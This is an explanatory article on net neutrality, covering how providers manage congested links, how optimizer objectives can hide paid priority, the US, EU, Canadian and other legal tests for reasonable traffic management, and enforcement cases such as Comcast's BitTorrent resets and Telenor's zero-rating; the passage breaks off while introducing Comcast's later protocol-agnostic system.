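# Net neutrality, opaque traffic management and how regulators could audit AI optimizers

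## How networks share capacity and what neutrality rules forbid

Net neutrality is the principle that companies selling internet access over fixed lines or mobile networks should carry their customers' traffic without favouring some websites, applications or senders over others. The legal scholar Tim Wu coined the term in 2003. Since then the European Union, India, California and others have made the principle binding, while in the United States three sets of federal rules have been struck down or repealed.

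Neutrality rules are hard to write because networks fill up, and a provider with a full link has to delay some traffic. A ban on all unequal treatment would outlaw ordinary engineering, but a loose ban would let a provider pass off a business deal as engineering. Regulators have spent some twenty years trying to tell the two apart, mostly from outside the network. This is even harder when software decides whose traffic to slow down based on what it learned from data.

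### A full link

Suppose four households share a link that can carry 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) at nine in the evening. One is streaming a film at 25 Mbit/s. Another is downloading a game update, which would run at 80 Mbit/s if the link had room. A third is on a video call that needs 4 Mbit/s. The fourth is downloading files at 40 Mbit/s with a peer-to-peer program, which collects pieces of a file from other users' computers instead of from one server. Their combined demand is 149 Mbit/s.

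Data cross the link in packets of up to about 1,500 bytes, each with a header that carries the addresses of sender and receiver. The router at the head of the link forwards packets one at a time and stores the rest in a queue. The link is congested when packets arrive faster than they can leave. Here the surplus is 49 Mbit/s, so a queue with room for 20 megabits fills in about 0.4 seconds. From then on the router has to drop some packets, and each packet that gets a place in the queue waits 0.2 seconds. The film keeps playing because the player has several seconds of video stored, but on the call a 0.2-second delay is enough for two people to keep talking over each other. The household that asked for the least capacity is affected most because the router sends packets in order of arrival, not because anyone chose that result.

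The overload does not last, because most senders slow down when their packets go missing. But each connection slows down separately, so a peer-to-peer program, which may have dozens open at once, keeps a larger share of the capacity than the film does. An operator that does nothing therefore still affects who waits, and tends to favor whoever opens the most connections.

Traffic management covers any method a provider uses to decide how packets queue, which ones go first, and which ones it slows or drops. With prioritisation, the provider puts the call's packets in a separate queue that the router empties first. Since the call takes only 4 Mbit/s, the other three households lose little capacity. A rate limiter is a device or software that holds some traffic to a speed cap. The usual design works like a bucket that fills with tokens at the permitted rate, and a packet may pass only if the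 bucket holds enough tokens to cover its size. Delaying a packet until enough tokens arrive is called shaping, and dropping it immediately is called policing. Shaping tends to produce a smooth, slow download, while policing tends to produce a fast burst followed by losses and resending, so the download pattern can help an outside observer work out what the provider is doing. Throttling is the broader term for holding traffic below the speed the network could give it, by any method.

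To slow only the film, or only the file sharing, the provider must first recognise it. Sometimes the addresses in the packet headers are enough. Deep packet inspection also reads the contents of the packets to classify them. Encryption now hides most of those contents, but the opening messages of an encrypted connection usually still include the website's name in readable form, and the sizes and timing of packets reveal much more. A provider that splits the link evenly among the four households does not need to recognise the traffic. This method is application-agnostic, meaning that it ignores which application or service the traffic belongs to.

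### What the rules forbid

Most neutrality rules contain the same three bans. An internet provider may not block lawful websites, applications or services. It may not throttle traffic because of the application or content it carries. It also may not carry some traffic ahead of the rest in return for payment or to favour its own services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, adopted all three as outright bans in 2015, and California later copied them into state law.

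Neutrality rules allow some unequal treatment. Differentiation means treating some traffic differently from other traffic, lawfully or not. Discrimination here means differentiation that a neutrality rule forbids because no accepted reason covers it. The main accepted reason is technical, and the law recognizes it in a clause that permits "reasonable" traffic management within limits. Moving the call to the front of the queue is differentiation, and many regulators would allow it for a good technical reason. Doing the same for a video service because the service paid is discrimination.

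The everyday meaning of "throttling" is broader than what neutrality rules ban. *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (van Schewick, 2026) recounts how Verizon severely slowed the mobile connection of Santa Clara County's firefighters during the Mendocino Complex fire of 2018 and would not restore it until they bought a more expensive plan. Barbara van Schewick is a Stanford law professor and long-standing advocate of neutrality rules. Verizon's conduct was throttling in the ordinary sense, but it slowed the whole connection regardless of application, and a ban on slowing particular applications does not clearly cover that. California addressed the problem in 2019 with a separate law that protects first responders in emergencies.

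### A scheduler with an objective

So far the provider has chosen methods by hand. It can also express its goal as a number and let software, called an optimizer, find the split of capacity that makes the number as large as possible. The quantity the optimizer maximises, including the weights on its parts, is the objective. A constraint is a limit the optimizer must respect even if breaking it would increase the objective.

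For the four households, let *x* be the speed each one gets and *w* its weight. A common objective in network engineering is

maximise *w*₁ log *x*₁ + *w*₂ log *x*₂ + *w*₃ log *x*₃ + *w*₄ log *x*₄

with the constraints that the speeds add up to no more than 100 and that no household gets more than it asks for. The logarithm makes each extra megabit count for less than the one before, so the optimizer gains little by starving one household to feed another. With equal weights it satisfies the film and the call in full and splits what is left evenly. Now raise the weight on the game download from 1 to 3, and then add a constraint that nobody falls below 20 Mbit/s unless they ask for less:

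| Household | Asks for | Equal weights | Game weighted 3 | Game weighted 3, floor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 25 | 25 | 19.2 | 20 |
| Game download | 80 | 35.5 | 57.6 | 56 |
| Video call | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| File sharing | 40 | 35.5 | 19.2 | 20 |

(Speeds in Mbit/s.)

The film now gets less than it needs, and a floor of 20 barely helps. Whether anyone has broken a rule depends on the reason for the weight of 3. If the household bought a faster plan, neutrality rules generally allow it. If the game's publisher paid the provider, it is paid priority. The speeds are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires seeing the weight and the reason for it.

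That is at least possible in this toy scheduler, because an engineer wrote the 3 into the code. An optimizer may instead follow a learned policy, a rule for choosing actions that comes from training on data rather than written instructions. There may then be no line of code that holds the weight, even though the optimizer behaves as if it had one.

### The United States: federal rules gone, a state law under pressure

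The FCC's power to make such rules has long been disputed. In 2008 it ordered the cable company Comcast to stop interfering with customers' peer-to-peer uploads, and in 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the order for lack of authority. The FCC wrote formal rules later that year. In 2014 the same court struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination because they imposed the duties of a common carrier (a firm that must serve all comers alike, such as a telephone company) on firms the FCC did not class as common carriers. In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a common-carrier service and adopted the three bans, which the court upheld. A new FCC majority voted to repeal the rules in December 2017. In 2019 the court let most of the repeal stand but struck down the part that barred states from making their own rules. The FCC voted to restore the rules in April 2024, but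 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit suspended them before they took effect and struck them down on 2 January 2025. It held that broadband is an "information service" under the statute, and it did not defer to the FCC's contrary reading because the Supreme Court had ended such deference in 2024. The FCC later deleted the rules from its rulebook.

That leaves regulation to the states, above all California, which passed its own law in 2018. Before it took effect, AT&T and Verizon exempted their own video apps from customers' data allowances. Van Schewick reports that both companies stopped as soon as the state could enforce the law. She considers this typical of such rules, since companies comply mostly because of the threat of enforcement and the regulator seldom has to act.

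The federal government is now using grant money to limit enforcement of that law. In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which provides roughly $42 billion to extend fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency that awards the grants, added Section 50 to the terms in November 2025. A state that takes the money must now commit not to enforce rate regulation, net neutrality rules or "other utility-style rules" against any provider that receives a share (NTIA, 2025). The agency defines neutrality rules broadly, including the three familiar bans, limits on data caps and any general standard of conduct for providers.

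The clause applies to a provider everywhere it operates in the state, including places where it has no BEAD projects. NTIA reasons that state rules raise a provider's costs wherever they apply, that higher costs make it more likely to default on its BEAD projects, and that it might spread the cost of complying over all its customers, including BEAD customers. This argument depends heavily on the size of those costs. They might be large for rate regulation, but that is much less obvious for a ban on slowing chosen applications, which mostly requires a provider not to do something.

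The commitment lasts as long as a provider has a grant in its construction period or in the "federal interest period", which for ordinary building projects ends ten years after the year the grant closes. Van Schewick puts the total at fourteen years. She also calculates that about 69% of California's BEAD money would go to five national companies (Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon's satellite service and SpaceX's Starlink), so the clause would shield three of the state's four big home-internet providers and two of its three big mobile carriers. New rules passed during those years would also be unenforceable against them.

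California had until 1 November 2026 to decide, according to Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*. Van Schewick had urged the governor to challenge the clause in court before taking the money. Instead, the state accepted the $1.4 billion while contesting the conditions, and was the last state to accept, as Johnson (2026) reported on 3 November in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. In a letter dated 2 November, summarised in The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026), the California Public Utilities Commission wrote that acceptance is not an agreement to stop complying with mandatory legal duties and cannot bind the other California authorities that enforce the law. NTIA replied that the award's terms "constitute the entire agreement", and two days later Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not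 Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, reported that the agency had still not changed its position. Van Schewick told the news site Ars Technica that, in her view, the letter preserves California's arguments without changing the terms.

The state's contracts with individual providers may force a decision in this dispute. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), a leaflet for the companies that will build the networks, requires each contract to contain the non-enforcement promise word for word, which gives each provider its own right to enforce the promise against the state. It tells companies not to sign a contract without the promise and to report any state that leaves it out. The California commission has said it will sign contracts if and when the disagreements are resolved. The state's net neutrality law is still on the books in December 2026, but whether the state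 can enforce it against the largest providers is in doubt.

### The European Union: rules in force, a rewrite under way

The EU has had binding rules since 2015, in Regulation 2015/2120. The regulation requires providers to treat all traffic equally and forbids them to block, slow or favour particular content, applications or services. It allows reasonable traffic management and a short list of exceptions. Under certain conditions, providers may also separately carry specialised services, which are services other than internet access that need a guaranteed quality to work. National regulators enforce the regulation under common guidelines from BEREC, the body in which they cooperate.

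In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to fold these rules into the Digital Networks Act, a single regulation for most of EU telecoms law. Cullen International's *The DNA explained* (2026) describes the changes to the open-internet provisions as limited. The Commission would gain the power to adopt binding acts on how companies may offer specialised services, and providers would report less about how they manage their networks. The reduced reporting matters because these reports are one of the few regular sources regulators have on what providers do to traffic.

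dig.watch's *Civil society groups warn EU Digital Networks Act could weaken net neutrality* reports that a coalition of these groups sees a larger loss, objecting that the proposal takes over the regulation but drops many of its recitals. Recitals are numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. They create no duties, but courts and regulators rely on them to interpret the articles. The complaint is compatible with Cullen International's description, since an act can keep nearly every article and still lose much of the text that explains them. One of the 2015 recitals, for instance, rules out the congestion exception for recurring congestion and points the provider towards building more capacity instead. Without a passage like that, a provider with a permanently crowded network has a better case for permanent restrictions.

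The articles are also still under negotiation. The Act needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Parliament's industry committee leads, and by late October its rapporteur, Michał Kobosko, had produced a draft report that was nearing the stage of committee amendments. The draft would create a class of "significant traffic providers", companies that account for at least 2% of peak downstream traffic in the EU, and push them towards paying telecoms operators, backed by mandatory dispute resolution. *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn* (2026), the source for this account, attacks the draft. It was published by the Disruptive Competition Project, a site run by a trade association of large technology companies, some of which would be paying. Fees for delivering traffic differ from fees for priority, but they would give operators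 and large senders a standing reason to bargain over carriage.

The consumer committee's draft opinion, which leaked in June, bears more directly on neutrality. In *Digital Networks Act* (2026), the campaign group epicenter.works found "dangerous loopholes for paid fast lanes" in the draft's amendments 36 to 41. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises on EU bills, wants net neutrality to remain a central safeguard but also wants exceptions for innovative services on 5G and very fast fixed networks. National governments were still well short of an agreed position on 2 June, the date of the Council of the European Union's progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

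Governments are still forming their positions. In late November Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called for more "differentiation" in broadband networks and for room in the Act to allow it, citing a lack of innovation at network level and the preparation for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Lensing (2026) replied on 1 December in *Hören Sie auf, an der Netzneutralität zu rütteln, Herr Wildberger!* ("Stop shaking net neutrality, Mr Wildberger!"), an open letter for the German digital-policy association D64. Lensing mainly objects that differentiation here means preference for payment, and that the minister has not said where he would draw the line. Lensing also argues that paid lanes would favour the American cloud giants over European start-ups and force small companies to negotiate with one provider after another across the single market.

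D64 also makes a narrower argument, which seems stronger, that existing law already allows specialised services where an application technically needs a certain quality, such as police and rescue communications. If that is right, the minister needs to name a service that is worth having and that the present rules prevent. Much of the industry's answer concerns network slices and how far a provider may sell them to ordinary customers. Slices are separate logical networks that share one physical 5G network, each with its own quality settings. Until the Act passes, the 2015 regulation remains the law.

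### The United Kingdom, Canada and India

The United Kingdom kept the EU regulation as domestic law after leaving the Union. In 2023 its regulator, Ofcom, loosened the guidance on the regulation, allowing providers, for example, to sell premium plans with better quality. Canada relies on an older rule in its Telecommunications Act that bars carriers from unjust discrimination and undue preference, and since 2009 its regulator has applied a specific test to traffic management. India's regulator banned discriminatory prices for data in 2016. In 2018 the government added a non-discrimination requirement to providers' licences, exempting specialised services and reasonable traffic management.

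## When the law accepts unequal treatment as reasonable management

Once an investigator knows that a provider slows some traffic, they need to find out whether the provider had a reason that the law accepts. The European Union, the United States and Canada each have an exemption for technical management, which an investigator can apply as a series of questions. The exemptions differ on who has to prove the reason, how closely the measure must fit it, and whether a provider can use congestion that occurs every evening as a reason.

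### The European test

The operative text is Article 3(3) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2120* (2015), which an investigator can take in three steps.

The investigator first asks whether the provider treated some traffic differently. Providers must carry all traffic "without discrimination, restriction or interference", regardless of sender, receiver or application. Unequal results do not prove a breach. Under BEREC's (2020) guidelines for national regulators, packets may arrive with different delays and still receive equal treatment, provided the network ignores their sender, content and application. In the example of the four households, the peer-to-peer program got a large share of the link because it opened many connections. The provider broke no rule, because the software that speeds up and slows down those connections runs on the customers' own devices, which the regulation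 does not cover.

If the provider did differentiate, the investigator asks whether the difference in treatment follows from what the traffic needs. The difference must rest on "objectively different technical quality of service requirements" of whole categories of traffic, not on commercial reasons. The relevant needs are low delay, little variation in delay (jitter), few lost packets and enough bandwidth. A video call suffers from a delay of 0.2 seconds and a game download does not, so a provider may put real-time applications into a separate category and send their packets first. It must put every application with similar needs into that category, so a fast queue for the provider's own calling app alone would fail. A slow queue for encrypted traffic would also fail, because BEREC does not accept encryption by itself as a technical difference.

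Reasonable management also may not monitor "specific content", which limits how a provider can recognise traffic. Under BEREC's definition, a provider may read a packet's headers, including the port numbers that often hint at the kind of application, but not the data that follows them. Ordinary management therefore may not read the website name in the opening message of an encrypted connection, because that name travels in the data.

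Proportionality is the hardest requirement to show. Under BEREC's test, a measure must have a legitimate aim, be backed by evidence that it serves that aim, be necessary, and strike a fair balance between the kinds of traffic affected. There must also be no equally effective method that interferes less. This last condition is the most demanding, because BEREC's own example of a less interfering method is equal treatment without traffic categories. A provider that favours some kinds of traffic must therefore be able to explain why splitting capacity evenly would not have worked.

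In *Draft for Further Guidance on 5G Network Slicing* (2026), epicenter.works treats this passage as a ranking, with application-agnostic measures ahead of measures aimed at a category of traffic. The campaign group was responding to BEREC's draft *Further Guidance on 5G Network Slicing* (2026), which deals, among other things, with providers that themselves assign kinds of traffic to quality levels. On this point, the draft's main text covers technical needs and commercial motives and leaves the other conditions to a footnote. The group fears that providers will therefore overlook proportionality. The legal test has not changed, since under the draft the main guidelines prevail in any conflict. The complaint about emphasis is still fair, because providers need no advance approval and the draft is meant to help them assess themselves.

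The last two conditions are that the measure must be transparent and last no longer than necessary. A provider that hides a technically sound measure still breaks the rule. A provider may leave a queueing rule installed permanently if it affects traffic only when the link is full. If the effect is permanent or keeps recurring, BEREC tells regulators to ask whether the measure is still reasonable.

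A measure that fails any of this, or that blocks or slows particular applications or categories, can survive only under one of three exceptions, which regulators must read strictly:

- The provider is obeying the law, for example a court order to block a site.
- The provider is protecting the security of the network or of users' devices, for example by blocking addresses that send attack traffic. BEREC allows continuous monitoring for threats, but it warns that security is a broad idea and that providers could use it to get around the rules.
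- The provider is preventing imminent congestion, or easing congestion that is "exceptional or temporary".

The recitals define exceptional congestion as unpredictable and unavoidable, as when a cable breaks, and it may last a long time. They define temporary congestion as a short surge, as when a crowd arrives in one mobile cell. Temporary congestion may be foreseeable, but if it happens so often that extra capacity would pay for itself, the provider has to add it. Even when the exception applies, the provider should try application-agnostic methods first, prefer slowing traffic to blocking it, confine the measure to the congested part of the network where feasible, and treat equivalent categories of traffic alike.

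The European Union regulation permits providers to differentiate between categories of traffic but forbids them to slow or discriminate between "specific categories". On a full link, the same act can fall under both rules, because sending a call first makes a film wait. The rules fit together best if the investigator looks at what each kind of traffic needs and loses. Moving a 4 Mbit/s call to the front barely affects the other households and improves the service overall, which the recitals give as the purpose of reasonable management. Holding films below the speed they need is slowing. The regulation gives no figure for the point where permitted differentiation becomes forbidden slowing.

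### Telenor Magyarország and the commercial motive

The first judgment on these provisions was *Telenor Magyarország Zrt. v Nemzeti Média- és Hírközlési Hatóság Elnöke* (2020), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts. Telenor sold Hungarian customers a package called MyChat with one gigabyte of data. Six applications, including Facebook, WhatsApp and Viber, did not count towards the gigabyte, an arrangement known as zero-rating. When the gigabyte ran out, the six kept working without restriction and Telenor slowed everything else. A second package, MyMusic, did much the same for a list of music and radio services. The Hungarian regulator ordered Telenor to end both practices.

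Telenor argued that customers had agreed to these terms, so only Article 3(2) applied. That paragraph covers agreements and commercial practices, and requires regulators to weigh the scale of the practice and the market positions of the companies. Telenor added that even under Article 3(3) the regulator had to show an effect on users' rights.

The Court rejected both arguments. A provider cannot use a contract to avoid the duty of equal treatment, and a regulator that finds a breach of Article 3(3) need not also examine Article 3(2). Slowing selected applications is unlawful in itself unless one of the three exceptions applies, so the regulator does not have to assess the effect on users or the market. The Court also held that any measure treating services unequally without resting on objective technical differences "must be regarded as being based on such 'commercial considerations'".

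This means investigators don't need to find a contract or an incriminating email. In guidelines published three months before the judgment, BEREC had already told regulators that they need not prove the motive and that the lack of a technical basis is enough. So a provider that slowed an application by mistake or out of habit fails the test, just as one that sold preferential treatment does.

The case was easy, however, because Telenor used a list of brand names to decide which traffic to slow once a customer's allowance ran out, and neither the list nor the allowance has anything to do with delay or packet loss. The judgment gives much less help where a provider separates traffic by technical type. BEREC's *Explanatory document on the Public Consultation* (2022) lists three further rulings of September 2021, against zero-rated options from Telekom Deutschland and Vodafone.

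### The American definitions

The FCC wrote its exemption for reasonable network management three times. In 2010, a practice was reasonable if it was "appropriate and tailored to achieving a legitimate network management purpose", taking into account the network's architecture and technology. In 2015, the FCC added that a practice counted as network management only if it had "a primarily technical network management justification", which excluded other business practices. To be reasonable, it also had to be "primarily used for and tailored to" a legitimate purpose. The FCC's *47 C.F.R. § 8.1* (2024), which never took effect, repeated the 2015 wording.

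An investigator applying the later text therefore asks what the practice was mainly for, whether that purpose is legitimate, and whether the practice fits it. The 2024 order recognised security, blocking unwanted traffic and relieving congestion as legitimate purposes. The word "primarily" leaves room for a second motive. If a speed cap relieves a crowded link and also nudges customers towards a more expensive plan, an American investigator has to decide which aim dominates, which probably means reading the provider's internal documents. A European investigator can ignore both aims and ask only whether technical differences in the traffic justify the cap.

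In the 2015 and 2024 rules, the exemption applied to the bans on blocking and throttling but not to the ban on paid priority, so a provider could not justify a paid fast lane as reasonable management. In the 2010 rules, the ban on unreasonable discrimination covered only fixed networks, so mobile carriers could slow applications without having to justify it.

None of these definitions is in force federally. They survive as models for drafting and, most importantly, in California's 2018 law, which adopts the 2015 wording and adds that a practice must be "as application-agnostic as possible". This requirement is close to the European approach of looking for a milder method.

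### The Canadian framework

Canada's Telecommunications Act uses "discrimination" for any unequal treatment and forbids only unjust discrimination. After a dispute over Bell Canada's slowing of peer-to-peer traffic, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) determined how this rule applies to networks in its *Review of the Internet traffic management practices of Internet service providers* (2009).

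The person who complains has to establish that a practice discriminates or puts someone at a disadvantage. The burden then passes to the provider. It must describe the practice, the need for it, its purpose and its effect, and if there is any degree of discrimination it must also

- demonstrate that the practice addresses the stated need "and nothing else";
- establish that it discriminates as little as reasonably possible;
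- demonstrate that it harms customers, competitors and anyone else as little as reasonably possible;
- explain, for a technical practice, why more capacity or different prices would not reasonably do the same job.

The demand to consider prices reflects the CRTC's strong preference for pricing over technical means of managing traffic. The CRTC calls monthly data caps and charges that vary by time of day "economic" practices, and it generally accepts them because they appear on the bill and let customers decide what to pay for. It treats investment in capacity as the main answer to congestion. In its news release, CRTC (2009) wrote that providers should use technical means such as shaping only "as a last resort".

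For retail services, a provider can introduce a traffic management practice without the regulator's prior approval. As CRTC (2011) later summarised the rule, the regulator reviews a practice when it receives a credible complaint. The 2009 decision does not cover measures used only for network security or temporary measures against unpredictable traffic surges.

A separate provision of the Act bars carriers from controlling the content they carry, or influencing its meaning or purpose, without the CRTC's prior approval. The CRTC held that this provision covers blocking, as well as noticeable degradation of live audio or video, such as internet calls and video conferences. Slowing other traffic needs approval only if the provider slows it so much that it is effectively blocked. The four showings above do not apply to approval under this provision.

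The table sets the tests side by side.

| Test | Who bears the burden | Purpose or effect | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3(3) | Regulator establishes unequal treatment; provider must supply its justification on request | Neither motive nor market effect needs proof; an objective technical difference decides | Contract terms and a published explanation of how management may affect quality and privacy |
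| US federal wording of 2015 and 2024 | Complainant, in a formal complaint, though the FCC could require the provider to produce evidence | Purpose, which must be primarily technical, plus a tailored fit | Accurate public information on management practices, performance and commercial terms |
| California | State has to make its case; the definition itself assigns no burden | As in the federal wording, plus the most application-agnostic method possible | Much as in the federal wording |
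| Canada, 2009 framework | Complainant shows discrimination; provider shows that it is not unjust | Both: a defined need, then the least discrimination and harm reasonably possible | On the provider's website, 30 days ahead: why, who, when, which traffic and the effect on speeds |

### Slowing all video at peak hours

Suppose a provider limits every video stream on its network to 2 Mbit/s, roughly enough for standard definition, between seven and eleven each evening. The cap covers all video services, including the provider's own, and the provider announces it openly. It says that video makes up most of the evening load, that players adapt by lowering the resolution, and that nobody loses access to anything.

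On the link that the four households share, the film drops from 25 Mbit/s to 2 and the video call from 4 to 2. The freed 25 Mbit/s go to the game download, which rises from 35.5 to 56, and to the file sharing, which now gets its full demand of 40. An even split would have fully met the demand of both the film and the call. The cap therefore moves capacity from the two households that use least to the two that use most.

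The cap fails the European test. It treats video differently without serving video's needs, since it takes away the bandwidth a film requires. The even split is a milder method that works better. Treating all video services alike does not help, because the ban on slowing covers whole categories as well as single services. BEREC also rejects the argument that lowering the resolution is just data compression, which the regulation permits only if the content arrives unmodified. The congestion exception does not apply either, because a provider must add capacity to deal with congestion that returns for four hours every evening.

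A customer's consent would probably not make the cap lawful either. Bird & Bird's *EU Court issues further guidance on net neutrality and zero-rating* reports that in July 2025 the CJEU found that a Romanian zero-rated option with a limit on video bandwidth breached Article 3(3), even though customers had selected it. If a broken cable halved the provider's capacity for a week, however, the provider might be allowed to slow video on the affected links, provided that dividing capacity evenly was not enough and that it lifted the cap when the repair was done.

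The answer is less certain under the American wording of 2015 and 2024. Relieving congestion is a legitimate purpose, and the definition does not exclude recurring congestion. But a cap that applies at fixed hours also slows video on links with spare capacity, so it is poorly tailored. If the provider sells an upgrade that removes the cap, the main purpose starts to look commercial. A cap that applied only on full links, with no upgrade on sale, would be more likely to qualify, especially on a mobile network, where capacity is harder to add. Under the 2010 rules, a mobile carrier would not have needed a defence. In California the cap would probably fail, because the even split was available and is more application-agnostic.

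In Canada, the result depends on the kind of video. To defend the cap on films, the provider would have to prove that its links were congested at those hours and explain why neither a higher evening price nor new capacity would solve the problem. The better result from an even split would count against it. Halving the speed of a live video call is likely to degrade it noticeably, so the provider would have needed approval before it began. The simplest solution would be to exempt calls, but the provider would then have to distinguish them reliably from films in encrypted traffic.

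### Do the exemptions leave providers guessing?

The three answers support an objection that economists and other critics of neutrality rules have long made, that a provider cannot know in advance what the exemption covers and will avoid useful practices to be safe. Nathan Simington, then an FCC commissioner, voted against the 2024 rules partly on this ground. In his dissent (Simington, 2024, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*), he argued that exceptions to neutrality always turn out so wide that they defeat the rule, so narrow that they prevent necessary management, or so vague that companies hold back for fear of breaking the law. He pointed out that even Tim Wu, in his 2003 paper, accepted that voice and video need different handling from email.

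Simington's dissent is strongest on the definition of reasonable management. In the 2024 order, the FCC accepted relieving congestion as a purpose but was sceptical of any method that is not application-agnostic. Simington thought this left it unclear whether a provider could prioritise delay-sensitive applications, which is a serious gap for a provider about to invest in such a service. He also argued that the order named no major case in the past decade of providers abusing their control over routing, so the uncertainty had little benefit. This argument is weaker, since providers may have behaved well partly because rules were in place or expected, as van Schewick has argued about California.

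European providers make a similar complaint. The European Commission's impact assessment for the Digital Networks Act reports that companies find it hard to tell beforehand whether an innovative service would comply. In June 2026, BEREC restated its view that there is no concrete evidence of the regulation holding back network slicing. In an earlier submission, epicenter.works attributed the calls for clarity to companies that want to renegotiate settled interpretations. Providers have an interest in complaining and BEREC has an interest in defending its guidelines, so a specific example of a service the rules had blocked would carry more weight than either statement.

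The argument for a loosely worded exemption is that a neutrality rule without any exemption would be unworkable, and a precise exemption would soon be out of date. A flat ban on unequal treatment would stop a provider from sending video calls ahead of other traffic. A fixed list of permitted techniques would limit providers to the engineering of the year the list was written. The CRTC declined to draw bright lines because networks, services and users' needs keep changing. Some companies told it that its framework could not work either, since nobody can determine the single best way to manage traffic. Others answered that a provider need only choose from a range of reasonable alternatives, and the CRTC's wording, "as little as reasonably possible", fits that answer.

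The uncertainty mostly affects measures that single out applications, where the scope for favouritism is greatest. A provider that divides capacity by household, or slows the heaviest users on a full link whatever they are doing, runs little risk under any of these tests. Simington replies that application-agnostic methods cannot give low delay to the services that need it. He argues that if priority is free, every sender will mark its packets as urgent, so he would use prices to decide which packets get priority, as the post office does with overnight delivery.

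Prices can do that without payments from the companies that send the traffic. Under the BEREC draft, a provider may charge subscribers for a low-delay option as long as the subscribers choose which applications use it. Subscribers who pay for it have a reason not to waste it on email. Such pricing does not cover every case, since some services need guaranteed quality along a whole route and many customers will never adjust a setting. But it narrows the disagreement considerably, to whether the sender may pay as well.

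## What decided the main enforcement cases

In three of the four best-known disputes over traffic management, no court ruled on whether the provider's technical reason was good enough. An appeals court threw out the finding against Comcast because the regulator lacked authority, Rogers gave up its practice before a hearing, and Verizon dropped its plan after a letter from the regulator's chairman. In the fourth, over Deutsche Telekom's StreamOn, the judges found a commercial distinction that made the technical argument irrelevant. In all four, the decisive evidence was about how the system chose whose traffic to slow.

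### Comcast and BitTorrent, 2007 to 2008

BitTorrent is a peer-to-peer program that, like most internet applications at the time, used the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) to deliver data complete and in order. If something goes badly wrong with a TCP connection, either computer can send the other a reset packet, which tells it to drop the connection. Comcast, then the second-largest broadband provider in the United States, installed equipment that used deep packet inspection to count its customers' peer-to-peer uploads in an area. When there were too many, the equipment sent reset packets to both ends of some connections, each forged to look as if it came from the other end. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, compared this to a telephone operator imitating each caller's voice to tell the other that the call is over.

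Comcast customers began to complain in 2007. That August a Comcast spokesman denied blocking any application and said "we don't throttle any traffic". The Associated Press ran its own tests around the country and reported in October that Comcast was interfering with file sharing. A month later EFF published stronger evidence. It had recorded the packets at both ends of a connection, compared the two logs, and found incoming reset packets that neither computer had sent. A bug in the file-sharing program could not explain this, because any reset the program sent would appear in the sender's log.

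Comcast now admitted the practice but said that it sent resets only when uploads in a neighbourhood passed a congestion threshold. One of its customers, Robert Topolski, tested this by uploading at different hours and on different days. Comcast's equipment cut off about 40% of his BitTorrent uploads whatever the time, and every upload he tried on Gnutella, another peer-to-peer network. He also estimated the equipment's location using a counter in each packet that every router on its path lowers by one. He inferred that the resets came after his packets had passed four routers and were leaving Comcast's network, which is too far along for equipment that serves a single neighbourhood. In July 2008 Comcast conceded that its system acted "regardless of the level of overall network congestion" and of the time of day.

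The FCC ruled against Comcast in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008). The complainants had shown interference, so Comcast had to show that its method was reasonable. The FCC required a "critically important interest" and a method "narrowly or carefully tailored" to it, a stricter test than the wording of its later rules. It assumed that easing congestion was important enough but found that the method did not fit that aim. Comcast's equipment cut off customers who used little capacity if they ran a targeted program, even at times, and probably in places, without congestion. It did not affect customers who used a great deal of capacity at the busiest hour with other programs. Jon Peha, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, compared this to blaming a traffic jam on the blue cars, even though removing the same number of cars of any other colour would end it just as well.

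The FCC then listed ways to manage congestion that did not single out an application. Comcast could charge for use above a monthly allowance, slow the heaviest users whatever they were running, or work with the makers of peer-to-peer software. It was hard for Comcast to argue that these were unworkable, because it had already promised to move its whole network to a method that ignored applications by the end of the year. Comcast also argued that it only delayed uploads and did not block them. The FCC answered that an upload cut off in this way resumes only if the program opens a new connection, and in Comcast's own tests 20% of the uploads it ended could not restart within a minute.

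The FCC noted that Comcast sold video on demand, which competed with peer-to-peer video, but it did not need to prove a motive and gave more weight to Comcast's secrecy. Comcast's terms of use mentioned only general limits on speed, so customers whose uploads failed would probably blame their peer-to-peer program. That would hurt the program's maker in the market even if Comcast never intended it.

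Two of the five commissioners dissented. Next TV's *FCC Hammers Comcast* reported that one of them, Robert McDowell, called the evidence "thin and conflicting" and complained that the FCC had not confirmed the charges independently. His criticism was fair on the scale of the blocking. Comcast admitted to ending about 10% of peer-to-peer uploads, outside tests suggested 40% or even 75% in some places, and the FCC never settled the figure. But Comcast had acknowledged in its own letter that the system ran regardless of congestion, which was the fact that mattered most to the tailoring test.

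Comcast paid no fine. The FCC ordered it to disclose within 30 days what its equipment had done, file a plan for ending the practice, and publish the thresholds of whatever replaced it. If Comcast failed to file, or broke its promise to stop by the end of the year, an order suspending the practice would take effect automatically. Comcast complied and appealed, and it had been using the replacement for fifteen months when the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2010). The court held that the FCC could use its general powers only to carry out duties that Congress had given it, and that statements of policy in a statute do not create such duties. It did not review the FCC's finding that Comcast's method was badly tailored, so that finding is not binding, though no court has rejected it.

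### A congestion rule that an outsider can read

Comcast's engineers gave a full account of the new system in *Comcast's Protocol-Agnostic Congestion Management System* (Bastian, Klieber and colleagues, 2010), also known as RFC 6057. It was issued through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains the internet's technical standards, but it is a description and not a standard. Comcast had tested the system in five towns between June and September 2008 and finished installing it on 31 December.

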